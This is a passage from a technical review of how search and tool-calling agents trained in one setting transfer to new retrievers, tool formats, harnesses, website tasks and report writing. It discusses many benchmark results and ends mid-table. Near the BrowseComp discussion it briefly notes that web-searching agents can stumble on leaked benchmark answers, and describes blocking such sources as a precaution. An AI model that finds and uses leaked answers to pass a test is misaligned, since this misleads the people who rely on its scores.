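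They did run Re-Invoke with the other retriever. This method prompts the 30-billion-parameter model to split up requests and to add example queries to the tool descriptions. Re-Invoke gained 5.2 points on both familiar and new collections, almost as much as ToolQP. With ToolQP's own retriever, ToolQP had beaten Re-Invoke by 2.4 points on familiar collections and 6.6 on new ones. Part of what ToolQP learned may work only with the retriever it trained with, though Re-Invoke may also work poorly with that retriever. Either way, ToolQP does about as well as Re-Invoke while using a far smaller model.

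Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, left out a different condition: they report no results for untrained models with the replacement retriever. They trained Qwen3 models with BM25, which matches words, and then replaced it with COLT, which matches meaning and had been fitted to the same tool catalog. Success rose at all three model sizes after the swap. They credit this rise to COLT's strength, which is the most natural explanation. With BM25, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 20.5% of requests before training and 41.5% after.

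Their workflow also shows that skill at choosing among results could help a model with a new search engine, even if its queries were no better. The model describes each sub-task once, before it sees any results, and then picks one tool from up to 15 candidates. The learned choice improved success by about 13% over always taking BM25's top result.

### How much the training engine matters

A separate question is whether an agent does best with the engine it trained on. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model separately with each of three engines over the 2018 Wikipedia copy: BM25, a fast approximate version of E5, and exact E5. It then tested each agent with all three engines and with Google. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over Bamboogle, SimpleQA and GPQA (graduate-level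 science questions).

| Trained with | Tested with BM25 | Approximate E5 | Exact E5 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 45.0 |
| Approximate E5 | 26.9 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 48.8 |
| Exact E5 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 32.6 | 48.5 |

These agents don't seem to need the search engine they were trained with. Switching from BM25 to Google at test time added 18 to 22 points, while changing the training engine never made a difference of more than 4. The agent trained with BM25 even scored lowest of the three when tested with BM25.

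Most of Google's advantage comes from SimpleQA, where the average rose from 25.4% with BM25 to 58.2% with Google. On GPQA it rose only from 29.5% to 31.3%. Google can find facts that the incomplete Wikipedia copy lacks. The study shows that the test engine matters much more than the training engine. It doesn't show how much training helped, because it reports no results for an untrained model.

The training engine did affect how often agents searched. The agent trained with an engine that returned random passages soon stopped searching. With BM25, the agent gradually searched more, apparently to make up for poor results, and with E5 it settled on a moderate number of searches. The table suggests that this difference between the BM25 and E5 agents has little effect on performance after the engines are swapped. The agent trained on random passages would have been a harder case, but the study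 did not test it with the other engines.

In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on live web search. They argue that training on live search is a "fundamental requirement" for robust research skills, because a fixed collection does not expose an agent to problems such as missing information and messy pages. They report that their agent scored up to 7.2 points higher than agents trained on local collections.

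That maximum matches the gap on Bamboogle between DeepResearcher and R1-Searcher, an agent trained on a local collection but tested on the web. He and colleagues reprint scores for seven question sets, on which DeepResearcher averages 61.8% and R1-Searcher 55.0%. This comparison is fairer than one with an agent confined to Wikipedia, since both agents used web search in testing. But their training recipes differ, and DeepResearcher also uses a second agent to read web pages in segments and extract what is relevant. Training one agent twice, once on the live web and once on a local collection, would isolate the effect of training on the live web.

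*LiteResearcher* (2026) argues for nearly the opposite approach. It identifies the noise and instability of the real web as the main obstacle to longer training, and trains agents in an isolated virtual world built to resemble the web's structure. On this view, an agent needs realistic pages and links but not the live web.

### Training without a real engine

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, went further and replaced the engine with a language model. For each query, this simulator writes five short documents. Its prompt contains the original question and the correct answer, along with an instruction to make the documents either useful or noisy. The probability of noisy documents rises during training:

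p(t) = p(start) + (4^t − 1) ÷ 3 × (p(end) − p(start))

Here t is the fraction of training completed. Halfway through, the probability has covered only a third of its range, so most of the increase comes late. Sun and colleagues tested every agent with Google. For the Qwen2.5-3B base model, average exact match over seven question sets was:

| Training | Score with Google |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
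| Simulator: 3B model, prompted only | 29.4 |
| Simulator: 14B model, fine-tuned to imitate search results | 34.5 |
| Real search engine | 32.8 |

Training with the best simulator gained 25.7 points and training with the real engine gained 24.0, which gives a transfer ratio of 1.07. Sun and colleagues label the real engine as Google, but *SSRL* (2025) reprints their Llama scores for the same baseline and lists the baseline's training engine as Wikipedia. If *SSRL* is right, the last row is itself a case of transfer, and the ratio doesn't apply.

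The untrained model is a weak baseline for judging the gain from training. Its score of 8.8 is lower than the 14.7 that the instruction-tuned version reached without searching, which suggests that the base model could hardly use the search tool. Sun and colleagues observed that another base model, Llama-3.2-3B, could not call the search engine properly at the start of training. A fairer baseline is the instruction-tuned Qwen model with a single round of Google results, which scored 25.1. The trained agent beat it by 9.4 points, helped by being allowed several searches.

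Because the simulator has the answer, even a vague query can bring back a document that contains it. This training does little to reward precise queries, yet the agent did as well with Google as one trained on a real search engine. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the plain outcome reward did not improve queries. Much of what carries over may be the ability to call the tool, read the results and give a short answer.

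*SSRL* removed even the simulator. The model writes a query, invents the search results itself and continues from there, so training can only improve how it uses what it already knows. At test time, real results replaced up to three of the invented ones. Scores are average exact match over six question sets:

| Model | Invented results | Real results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 | 41.9 |
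| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 47.9 |

Three of the four models could use real results immediately. *SSRL* made the switch easier by first removing patterns from the real results that had not occurred in training, and it concludes that transfer depends on keeping the formats aligned. It doesn't report results for the untrained models in the same search loop, so the closest comparison is again a single round of Google results, with which the smaller Llama model scored 24.9 and the larger one 39.2. Compared with those scores, training helped the smaller model a great deal and the larger one hardly at all.

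The larger Llama model lost most on Bamboogle and on the two single-hop sets. On Natural Questions, for example, its score fell from 48.0 to 33.2, while on the multi-hop set 2WikiMultiHopQA it rose from 35.2 to 39.2. Perhaps the model could already answer many of the simpler questions without searching, and the real passages led it to wrong answers. When *SSRL* limited later real searches to cases where the model seemed uncertain, the score rose from 40.2 (with every invented result replaced) to 41.7, and the number of searches fell from 2.6 to 1.5 per question. The score was still below the 43.1 the model reached with no search engine.

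## Changing the tool format, the tool set or the surrounding program

Companies that adopt a search agent usually have their own harness and their own tools, with different names and arguments. The new interface can cause problems even if the search engine behind it is the same.

Training does little to reward reading the tool instructions. In Search-R1 those instructions are the same for every question, so a model that reads them and a model that has memorized the format make the same calls and get the same reward. Each successful attempt also makes the model more likely to produce the same tags around a query, not just the same query.

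Here is the same search in the two formats Zhao and colleagues compared, tags and Hermes. The parentheses stand for the tags, and the argument names are illustrative.

```
(search) Britney Spears birthplace (end search)

{"name": "search", "arguments": {"queries": ["Britney Spears birthplace"], "top_k": 3}}
```

A model trained only on the first format could fail with the second in several ways:

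- It writes the old tags. The harness finds no tool call and never runs the search.
- It writes the new structure but gives the query as plain text where the tool expects a list, and gets an error.
- The new tool is called "find_documents", and the model keeps calling "search".
- The results contain only titles and links. The model answers from the titles because it has never had to open a page.
- The new harness allows 40 turns, and the model still stops after two or three.

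In the first three cases, the model may produce the right query and fail only because of syntax. In the last two, the way it learned to search doesn't suit the new setting.

### Renamed and rearranged tools

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, measured how much agents depend on the names of their actions. They replaced the names with synonyms or meaningless symbols without changing the tasks or the action descriptions. AgentLM-14B, a model fine-tuned on recorded trajectories from the same environments, scored 61.2 in WebShop with the original names, but 4.4 and 3.1 with the two sets of new names. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 46.0 with the original names and slightly more with the new ones.

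Their results for Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld include scores from before training. The untrained model scored 46.0 with the original names and averaged 49.5 with the new ones. After SFT, its score rose 5 points to 51.0 with the original names but fell 12.5 points to 37.0 with the new ones. Gu and colleagues observed trained agents that kept calling actions by names that no longer existed.

SFT, which trains models to copy recorded calls exactly, may tie them to tool names more strongly than reinforcement learning does. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. They rewrote a set of tools in up to 32 ways, for example by merging several tools into one, splitting one into several, or spreading one action over a sequence of calls. Every version allowed the same actions. Across 11 models, success ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on the version. Merging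 all the tools in a domain into one lowered success by a median of 19 points, while splitting tools did little harm. Success also varied by 32 points for two closed models from 2026, so the problem isn't limited to small or old models.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with SFT and with reinforcement learning. With both methods, training on the original tools alone left most of the sensitivity in place. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of versions improved performance on those versions and on new combinations of the same changes, but not on new kinds of change. It also avoided the losses that SFT caused on other versions. If search agents behave the same way, an agent trained on both tags and Hermes would handle both, but it might still fail with a third format.

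### Tools absent from training

In an informal test in 2025, developers gave their search agent tools it had never used. They had trained web agents to search and read pages, and code agents to use a Python interpreter, both with SFT and then reinforcement learning. For the test, they described the new tools in the prompt and set tasks from GAIA.

The code agent used the new tools correctly on the first attempt. In one task, it searched the web for the density of honey and used the result in a calculation. The web agent chose suitable tools at the right moments, but most of its calls failed. The Python tool required code between triple backticks, and an image tool required a structured object with every field filled in and no extra spaces. The web agent usually got these details wrong, which ended the task with an error.

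The developers credit the code agent's success to the strict formats in its training. But the agent started from a model specialized in code, which may have handled such formats well before that training. The test comes with no success rates, so it is weak evidence of how often either result occurs. Still, it suggests that a search agent can learn fairly generally when to use a tool, while its ability to write the call remains narrow.

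In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) report results on a simpler task. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public sets of tool-calling examples and tested each model on all three. The prompt format stayed the same, while the tools and the style of request changed. A model had to reproduce the reference calls exactly. The table shows the change from the untrained model in percentage points, averaged over the six sizes.

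| Trained on | Method | Tested on xLAM | Tested on ToolACE | Tested on Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | SFT | +14.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| xLAM | GRPO | +9.5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| ToolACE | SFT | +1.6 | +4.5 | −0.4 |
| ToolACE | GRPO | −11.1 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Glaive | SFT | −8.9 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| Glaive | GRPO | +2.8 | +2.0 | +2.2 |

SFT was better when the training and test sets matched. Laskar and colleagues report that, of 54 transfer comparisons, GRPO was best in 29, SFT in 19 and SFT followed by GRPO in six, with an average margin of less than one point between GRPO and SFT. However, 18 of those comparisons involve models trained on a mixture of all three sets, so their training data included examples from the test set's source. In the other 36, GRPO was best in 25 and SFT in eight.

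That is a clearer advantage for reinforcement learning, but neither method produced much transfer. Averaged over the six pairings of different datasets, GRPO lowered scores by 0.6 points and SFT lowered them by 2.0. GRPO's average is negative because of one pairing, training on ToolACE and testing on xLAM. There the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 76.6% to 41.4%, the smallest and largest models each lost about 20 points, and the other three gained or lost little. This irregular pattern across sizes looks more like unstable training than an effect of differences between the datasets. ToolACE often requires the model to call no tool and xLAM always requires a call, which could explain some of the loss, but the correct response is to call no tool even more often in Glaive, and training on it caused no such collapse.

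### When a call fails

A tool can also stop working in the middle of a task. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how models cope with this and with confusing sets of tools. The models it tested are not search agents, and each task is a single request that requires the right tool call, not a search through documents over many turns.

They altered 199 requests in 22 ways. Rewording the request or the tool descriptions lowered every model's score by less than five points. Other changes added tools with the same name or a similar function, or gave tools misleading names and descriptions. To simulate failed calls, the harness intercepted the model's first call and returned an error, such as a timeout or a message that a parameter was no longer valid. The score then depended on what the model did next.

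The table compares four versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy is in percent, drops are in percentage points, and the margins are 95% intervals.

| Version | Accuracy on unaltered requests | Drop with duplicate or similar tools | Drop with misleading names and descriptions | Drop after a failed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8 ± 7.0 | 19.5 ± 7.5 | 44.6 ± 7.4 | 23.7 ± 7.3 |
| After SFT | 59.8 ± 6.8 | 18.4 ± 7.6 | 44.3 ± 7.4 | 57.7 ± 6.8 |
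| After reinforcement learning | 63.8 ± 6.5 | 14.3 ± 7.5 | 45.0 ± 7.3 | 31.5 ± 7.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on altered requests | 64.3 ± 6.5 | 14.7 ± 7.4 | 33.1 ± 7.6 | 23.1 ± 7.1 |

Subtracting the last column from the first gives the accuracy after a failed call. It was 37.1% before training and 32.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, so the model became worse at recovering. The same happened with a smaller Qwen model (36.8% to 32.5%) and a Llama model (34.4% to 33.2%), although both improved by more than ten points on unaltered requests. All three changes are small compared with the error margins, but they go in the same direction. SFT did far more damage, leaving the 3-billion-parameter model with about 2% accuracy after a failed call.

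Zhou and colleagues emphasize a more encouraging result for their own version, which was trained on altered requests but not on failed calls. After a failed call, its performance dropped by 23.1 points, 8.4 fewer than the ordinary version's. They attribute this to greater persistence. Their version stopped without making another call in 34% of its failures, compared with 47% for the ordinary version. This is some evidence that persistence can transfer to a new kind of problem. But the drop was almost the same before any tool training, so much of the benefit came from avoiding a loss that ordinary training had caused.

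Search agents could have a similar weakness, because an agent trained with Search-R1's local engine gets practice with unhelpful results but almost none with tool timeouts.

### MiniMax's account of its M2 model

The company MiniMax had a related problem with M2, its large open-weight model for coding, search and office work. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025) says the team initially expected that more tools would make the agent more general. The team started with a Python interpreter, a search engine and a browser, then added more tools of more kinds. Benchmark scores rose, but performance would "plummet" after even a small change to the environment, such as a different harness.

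MiniMax concluded that adding tools had varied only one part of what an agent encounters. The system prompt, the user's request, the files or websites the agent works on, and the tools' responses can also change, so the team built training data that varied all of these. For search, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that several stronger models produced the example trajectories, and that MiniMax changed the harness between runs so that M2 would not depend on one arrangement of tools.

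MiniMax says the resulting model did better than expected in internal tests with unfamiliar harnesses, but gives no scores. For a later version, M2.5, MiniMax reports 79.7% on SWE-bench Verified with one unfamiliar coding harness and 76.1% with another. These scores are good evidence that M2.5 can work in more than one harness, but they don't show that the varied data was responsible, because there is no comparison with a model trained without it.

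M2 reasons between tool calls, and it still depends on the harness to include that earlier reasoning in its input at later steps. Many harnesses delete a model's reasoning to save space, and MiniMax attributes much of the community's feedback about poor performance to this deletion.

### A harness that keeps track of the search

Harness-1 is a search agent built on gpt-oss-20b. It collects up to 30 documents, and another model writes the answer. Its developers expected the model to depend on its harness, so they designed the two together. Most search agents have to track their progress by rereading a growing transcript. In *Harness-1*, the harness records this progress and shows the model a short summary at each turn.

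| What the harness keeps | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Documents found so far, shortened and mostly without duplicates | Which ones to read |
| The set to be returned, with an importance tag for each document | What to add, remove or promote |
| The full text of everything retrieved | What to look at again |
| Names and dates that appear in several documents | Which connection to follow |
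| Results of checks on the model's claims | Which claims to check |
| Search history and remaining space | When to change approach or stop |

One test question asks for the name of the project manager in a drug's approval letter, and identifies the drug only by clues such as its side effects and a study about it. The first search found six documents, and the harness automatically added them all to the set to be returned. The model marked two as highly important. Later, a search for an exact phrase found nothing, so the model searched for the drug's application number, found the letter and read it in full. It finished in 18 turns with all the relevant documents.

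For SFT, GPT-5.4 produced 899 usable trajectories in the same harness from four families of tasks: hard web questions, synthetic web questions, patents and financial filings. Reinforcement learning then used 3,453 questions, all about financial filings, compared with Search-R1's 221,328. The reward included a bonus for using a variety of tools. Without it, the agent relied on searching and did too little checking and selection, and its recall leveled off at about 53% instead of 60%.

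The main measure is recall of relevant documents in the final set. The developers compare Harness-1 with Context-1, an agent of the same size with a simpler harness. They report that Harness-1 scores an average of 7.9 points higher on the four related benchmarks (8.4 in their table of scores) and 17.0 points higher on four held-out ones. They attribute this pattern to the model having learned general operations, such as refining a set of documents and checking a claim before relying on it, which transfer better than patterns specific to one subject.

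Other comparisons from the same table don't show this pattern. The figures below are Harness-1's advantage in percentage points. "Found" counts every relevant document the agent came across, including those missing from its final set.

| Compared with | Final set, related | Final set, held-out | Found, related | Found, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-1 | +8.4 | +17.0 | +8.1 | +2.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | +16.6 | +6.2 | +20.1 | +6.7 |
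| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | +51.0 | +42.6 | +36.1 | +7.3 |

Harness-1's advantage is larger on held-out benchmarks than on the others only when it is compared with Context-1 on the final set of documents. On the held-out benchmarks, Context-1 found nearly as many relevant documents as Harness-1 (79.4% against 81.5%) but kept far fewer of them (57.9% against 74.8%). The 17-point gap in documents kept therefore mostly reflects better selection. General skill at selecting documents would explain this, but so would a harness that makes documents harder to lose, or an unusual weakness in Context-1. The comparison with the untrained model is the closest to a held-out change, and there the gain is smaller on held-out benchmarks, though still very large.

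The harness was also the same in all eight benchmarks. "Held-out" here means new questions and sometimes new document collections, so the results provide little evidence of how the agent would do with different tools.

To estimate the harness's contribution, the developers ran GPT-5.4, without further training, in three harnesses on three related benchmarks. Its recall was 51.1% in a minimal search loop, 80.7% in Context-1's harness and 84.9% in Harness-1's. The 4.2-point gain from Context-1's harness to Harness-1's is about half of Harness-1's advantage over Context-1 on related benchmarks. A smaller model might gain more from help with its records, or less if it used them badly. There is no such test on the held-out benchmarks, so we don't yet know how much of the 17 points comes from the harness.

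The developers also switched off parts of the harness without retraining the model and tested it on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. Recall of the documents containing the answer fell by 7.9% (in relative terms) without importance tags and by 3.9% without the checking tool. It rose by 1.6% when the harness stopped removing near-duplicates. With all these parts off, it fell by 6.4%, which is less than the drop from removing importance tags alone, so the individual figures are probably noisy. Recall of all relevant documents fell by 12.2%, from 58.4% to 51.3%. On questions that the agent now failed, it typically searched more and read and checked less.

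This is the closest the paper comes to testing the agent in a different harness. The developers regard it as their cleanest evidence that the gains come from the harness and not from the model. But a trained model may do badly without these parts because it was trained with them, and a model trained without them might have learned to manage.

With the extra parts off, the agent's recall was 51.3%, about the same as Context-1's 50.0% on the full benchmark and far above the 10.9% of untrained gpt-oss-20b, which also suggests that training mattered a great deal. The comparison with the untrained model is rough because the stripped-down agent kept the tools it had trained with. A fairer test would run gpt-oss-20b in the full harness before and after training, then run the trained model in Context-1's harness.

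## From multi-hop questions to web browsing and long reports

Papers on search agents use the word "browsing" for three different tasks. One is finding an obscure fact, as in BrowseComp. *Beyond Turn Limits* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical question from its training data. It describes an academic who once directed a public affairs institute in the Midwest, co-wrote a book on religion with a Pulitzer Prize winner and published a memoir about a grandfather's gambling, and asks which New England city this person left for college. The answer, Fall River, is as short as the answers in Search-R1's training set, but finding it takes many more searches.

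Another task is operating a website. The WebArena benchmark tests this on sites that include a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's management pages. According to *WebOperator* (2025), the benchmark has 812 tasks, and a program checks each result against a known target. In some tasks the agent only has to find information, while in others it has to change something on the site.

The third is gathering material for a long report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the main difficulty of this task as reconciling sources and organizing them into a consistent account, rather than looking up scattered facts.

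### Obscure facts

Fact-finding is the task most like multi-hop training, so transfer should be easiest to see there. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent on 830 BrowseComp questions, searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They tested each model with BM25 and with a much stronger retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 (%) | Accuracy with strong retriever (%) | Searches per question with strong retriever |
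|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 4.1 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 21.1 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |

The Search-R1 agent did no better than Qwen3-32B, a general model without this search training. Qwen3-32B is newer than the model Search-R1 started from, so the training may have helped an older model catch up. But the agent failed on nine questions out of ten, even with the strong retriever. Xu and colleagues' agents, trained on Wikipedia and tested with Google, scored even lower on the original BrowseComp, at most 2.6%.

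The obvious explanation is that the agents searched too little. The Search-R1 agent made fewer than two searches per question, which is about what its training rewarded. Training can't be the only reason for so few searches, though, since Qwen3-32B searched even less. The two gpt-oss rows use the same weights, but a setting that makes the model reason longer multiplied its searches by 13 and more than doubled its accuracy. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B all the relevant documents, it answered 83% of the questions correctly, so it could understand the evidence but hadn't found it by searching.

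Agents trained on harder questions do much better on this benchmark. *ClueFlow* (2026) reports 48.3% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after SFT on synthetic research questions. That is almost five times Search-R1's best score, but the newer starting model, a strong teacher and a harness that keeps track of the research all contribute to the difference.

### Harder questions or reinforcement learning?

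Tang and colleagues better isolate the effect of question difficulty. They argue that an agent can answer questions like those in HotpotQA with shallow searching, so it never has to learn persistence. They start each of their own questions from a person with a moderately popular Wikipedia page. A language model writes a question that requires at least four other web pages, none from Wikipedia, and then replaces specific details with vaguer descriptions. They throw out any question that a search engine or a model without tools can answer directly.

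They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-32B on successful trajectories from stronger models, one using trajectories for HotpotQA questions and the other using trajectories for their own questions. They then trained the second version by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward to produce the agent DeepMiner. The table also includes two more sets of hard search questions, xbench-DeepSearch and the Chinese-language BrowseComp-ZH.

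| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, HotpotQA questions | 15.6 | 21.8 | 47.0 | 51.4 |
| SFT, harder questions | 21.2 | 28.0 | 53.0 | 54.4 |
| SFT, harder questions, then reinforcement learning | 33.5 | 40.1 | 62.0 | 58.7 |

Training on harder questions added between 3 and 6 points. Tang and colleagues conclude that conventional multi-hop questions are insufficient, but the model trained on HotpotQA scored 15.6% on BrowseComp, which equals or beats the scores they list for every earlier open search agent, including one with 72 billion parameters. Training on ordinary multi-hop questions can apparently prepare a model for web research if the model imitates a strong searcher and has up to 100 turns. It is unclear how much of the 15.6% came from training, because the comparison doesn't include the original Qwen3-32B in the same harness.

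Reinforcement learning then added 12.3 points on BrowseComp, 12.1 on BrowseComp-ZH and 9.0 on xbench-DeepSearch, but only 4.3 on GAIA. The gain on BrowseComp is nearly as large as the gain on the training questions, where the average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.60. This isn't very surprising, since in both sets a hidden entity has to be identified from several vague clues. GAIA is less similar to the training questions because it mixes browsing with other skills. The starting score on GAIA was also already above 50, and its text-only version has just 103 questions, so 4.3 points would be four or five answers. The results fit the idea that transfer shrinks as tasks become less like the training questions, but one GAIA result isn't enough to establish it.

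Du, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSeeker-v2*, reached similar or better scores without any reinforcement learning of their own. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,600 trajectories. They changed the method from their first version by building the questions from larger networks of linked pages, giving the agent that produced the trajectories more tools, and dropping any trajectory that needed only a few tool calls. The remaining trajectories averaged about 65 steps.

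OpenSeeker-v2 scored 46.0% on BrowseComp, up from 29.5% for the first version. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent of the same size trained with further pre-training, SFT and reinforcement learning, scored 43.4%. OpenSeeker-v2 also beat it on BrowseComp-ZH (58.1% against 46.7%), HLE (34.6% against 32.9%) and xbench-DeepSearch (78.0% against 75.0%).

Reinforcement learning can still help. In the same comparison, another agent, WebSailor-V2, rises from 24.4% to 35.3% on BrowseComp between its SFT version and its final one, about the same gain as DeepMiner's. But OpenSeeker gained more, 16.5 points, from better trajectories, so we can't assume that a high score comes from reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues changed three things at once and didn't test them separately, so it isn't clear which one mattered. The teacher may also have learned its search habits through reinforcement learning, in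 which case SFT would be passing them on with little compute.

Agents with equal benchmark scores may also differ in how well their skills transfer. In the experiments on renamed tools and failed calls described earlier, SFT tended to tie models to the details of their training set-up more than reinforcement learning did. Du and colleagues tested OpenSeeker-v2 only on search benchmarks, so its habits could work as well as the other agents' on those benchmarks but fail more easily elsewhere.

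### What happens when the context fills up

A long search can fill the model's input, mostly with web pages, before the model has an answer. Tang and colleagues found that tool results were typically five to ten times as long as the model's own text, and that a limit of 32,000 tokens allowed only 10 to 15 turns.

Their solution is a sliding window. When five tool results have accumulated, the harness replaces the older ones with a note that the model can run the tool again if necessary. It keeps all of the model's reasoning. This lets an agent make almost 100 tool calls within the same 32,000 tokens.

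Tang and colleagues tested the window alone by giving it to gpt-oss-120b without further training. With a 32,000-token limit, the model's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 9.0% to 33.3%. That is almost the same as DeepMiner's score after all its training, though gpt-oss-120b is a larger model and this test may have covered only some of the questions. With a 128,000-token limit, the window added only 3 points because the model ran out of space less often.

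*Iris* (2026) measures the same effect on stronger agents. Its smaller model, Iris-mini, has 35 billion parameters and was trained in alternating rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning on questions built from linked web pages. The simplest strategy the paper tests, discard-all, deletes the whole history and restarts the question if the context reaches a set length before the agent gives a final answer. A second strategy, retry, summarizes a failed attempt and adds the summary to the next one.

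| Iris-mini | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | DeepSearchQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context management | 64.7 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 43.2 |
| Discard-all | 82.2 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 52.3 |
| Discard-all and retry | 85.9 | 85.1 | 89.9 | 52.4 |

Throwing everything away raised the BrowseComp score by 17.5 points, more than DeepMiner gained from reinforcement learning. This strategy works because the agent gets several attempts at a question and stops when one produces an answer. Two other 30-billion-parameter agents in the comparison, REDSearcher and FORT-Searcher, gained 15.3 and 16.3 points from it.

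The gains are smaller on the other benchmarks. *Iris* attributes the difference to how often the agent runs out of space. HLE depends more on expert knowledge, so extra searching helps less. HLE gained only about half as much as BrowseComp despite having the lowest starting score, so room for improvement doesn't explain the difference.

Context management can only help an agent that keeps searching. The Search-R1 agent in Chen and colleagues' test stopped after fewer than two searches and would almost never have reached the context limit. Because the benefit of the harness depends on how the agent was trained, adding up separate contributions from each would be misleading. A model can also learn to manage its context. *Traverse* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to compress its history, and reports that this works much better than compression at a fixed length.

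Iris-mini's 64.7%, scored without context management, is a better measure of what it learned in training than its 82.2%. Under the same condition, OpenSeeker-v2 scored 46.0% and FORT-Searcher 55.9%. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Iris-mini started from Qwen3.6, a later generation than OpenSeeker's Qwen3. *Iris* gives no scores before search training for Qwen3.6 or for the larger Qwen3.5 model behind Iris-pro.

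By September 2026, the best systems were close to the maximum score on BrowseComp. *Iris* lists 91.2% for Kimi-K3, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0% for Claude Fable 5, and its own 397-billion-parameter Iris-pro reached 88.6% with discard-all. The highest score in Tang and colleagues' 2025 comparison was 51.5%, by OpenAI Deep Research. Agents searching the live web can sometimes find the benchmark's own questions and answers, so *Iris* and OpenSeeker-v2 block pages on Hugging Face, a site that hosts such datasets. *Glasseek* (2026) also blocks access to local answer files. A persistent agent is presumably more likely to come across a leaked answer, so these precautions matter more as agents improve.

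### Operating a website

A high BrowseComp score is weak evidence that an agent can fill in a form or cancel an order. No study seems to have tested a search agent trained on questions on WebArena. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, trains what it calls a web agent, but it uses questions for both training and all four web tests: SimpleQA, GAIA, WebWalkerQA and BrowseComp. According to *Web$hell* (2026), WebWalkerQA requires an agent to collect evidence by following links from a given page, while a checked version of WebArena also requires it to modify content.

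The closest evidence concerns a different kind of narrow training. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that practices elementary actions on websites gets better at whole tasks. They built 65 small websites and identified 37 of these actions, such as setting a price filter with a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on about 3,100 short recordings, most containing a single action.

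The practice worked for the actions themselves. On 13 websites that the model hadn't trained on, success at single actions rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. If a task requires three actions in a row and each succeeds independently, the chance of completing it is the cube of the success rate:

0.553³ ≈ 0.17 and 0.803³ ≈ 0.52

Full-task success did not rise sharply, even though Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that this kind of formula fits untrained agents well. The table shows the percentage of full tasks completed. WebArena-Lite is a smaller version of WebArena, and WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web use live websites.

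| Set-up | Unseen small websites | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 38.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 | 17.9 |
| Single agent, trained | 39.2 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 8.6 |
| Planner with untrained executor | 45.2 | 30.7 | 59.9 | 21.8 |
| Planner with trained executor | 58.1 | 36.4 | 65.5 | 33.9 |

The trained agent was no better on the small websites and clearly worse on the other three benchmarks. It had learned that an episode ends after one action, so it often stopped before using the rest of what it had practiced. Its training instructions had also named the action to perform, whereas real tasks give only a goal. Keeping the agent from stopping early was not enough to fix the problem.

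The remedy was to divide the work between two copies of the same model. An untrained copy looks at the page and gives one short instruction at a time, such as to set a particular filter. The trained copy, the executor, then has up to 15 browser actions to carry it out. This raised success on WebArena-Lite from 27.1% to 36.4%. Planning alone added 3.6 points, and training the executor added the other 5.7. On the small websites, success on tasks with at least three elementary actions rose from 14.5% to 33.3%.

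This was SFT on clicks and forms, not reinforcement learning on questions, so it can't show how a search agent would do on WebArena. But the early stopping resembles what Search-R1 did on BrowseComp-Plus. In both cases the model seems to have learned how long a task should last as well as how to do it. The planner's success also shows that an agent can have a useful skill even when its score falls after training. A test of search agents on WebArena should therefore include a version with a planner, and report information tasks separately from tasks that change the site. Until someone runs that test, simulated shops such as WebShop are the closest substitute.

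### How agents trained on short answers write reports

Direct evidence on reports comes from *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which tested open search agents on four benchmarks that require long answers: SQAv2 on scientific literature, HealthBench on health care, ResearchQA on academic questions from many fields, and DeepResearch Bench on general research tasks. Language models grade the answers against rubrics, lists of criteria that people wrote or checked. HealthBench subtracts points for harmful content, so a score can be negative.

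| Agent | Average | SQAv2 | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained mainly on short answers* | | | | | |
| ASearcher-Web-7B | 10.3 | 26.9 | 7.8 | 19.4 | −13.0 |
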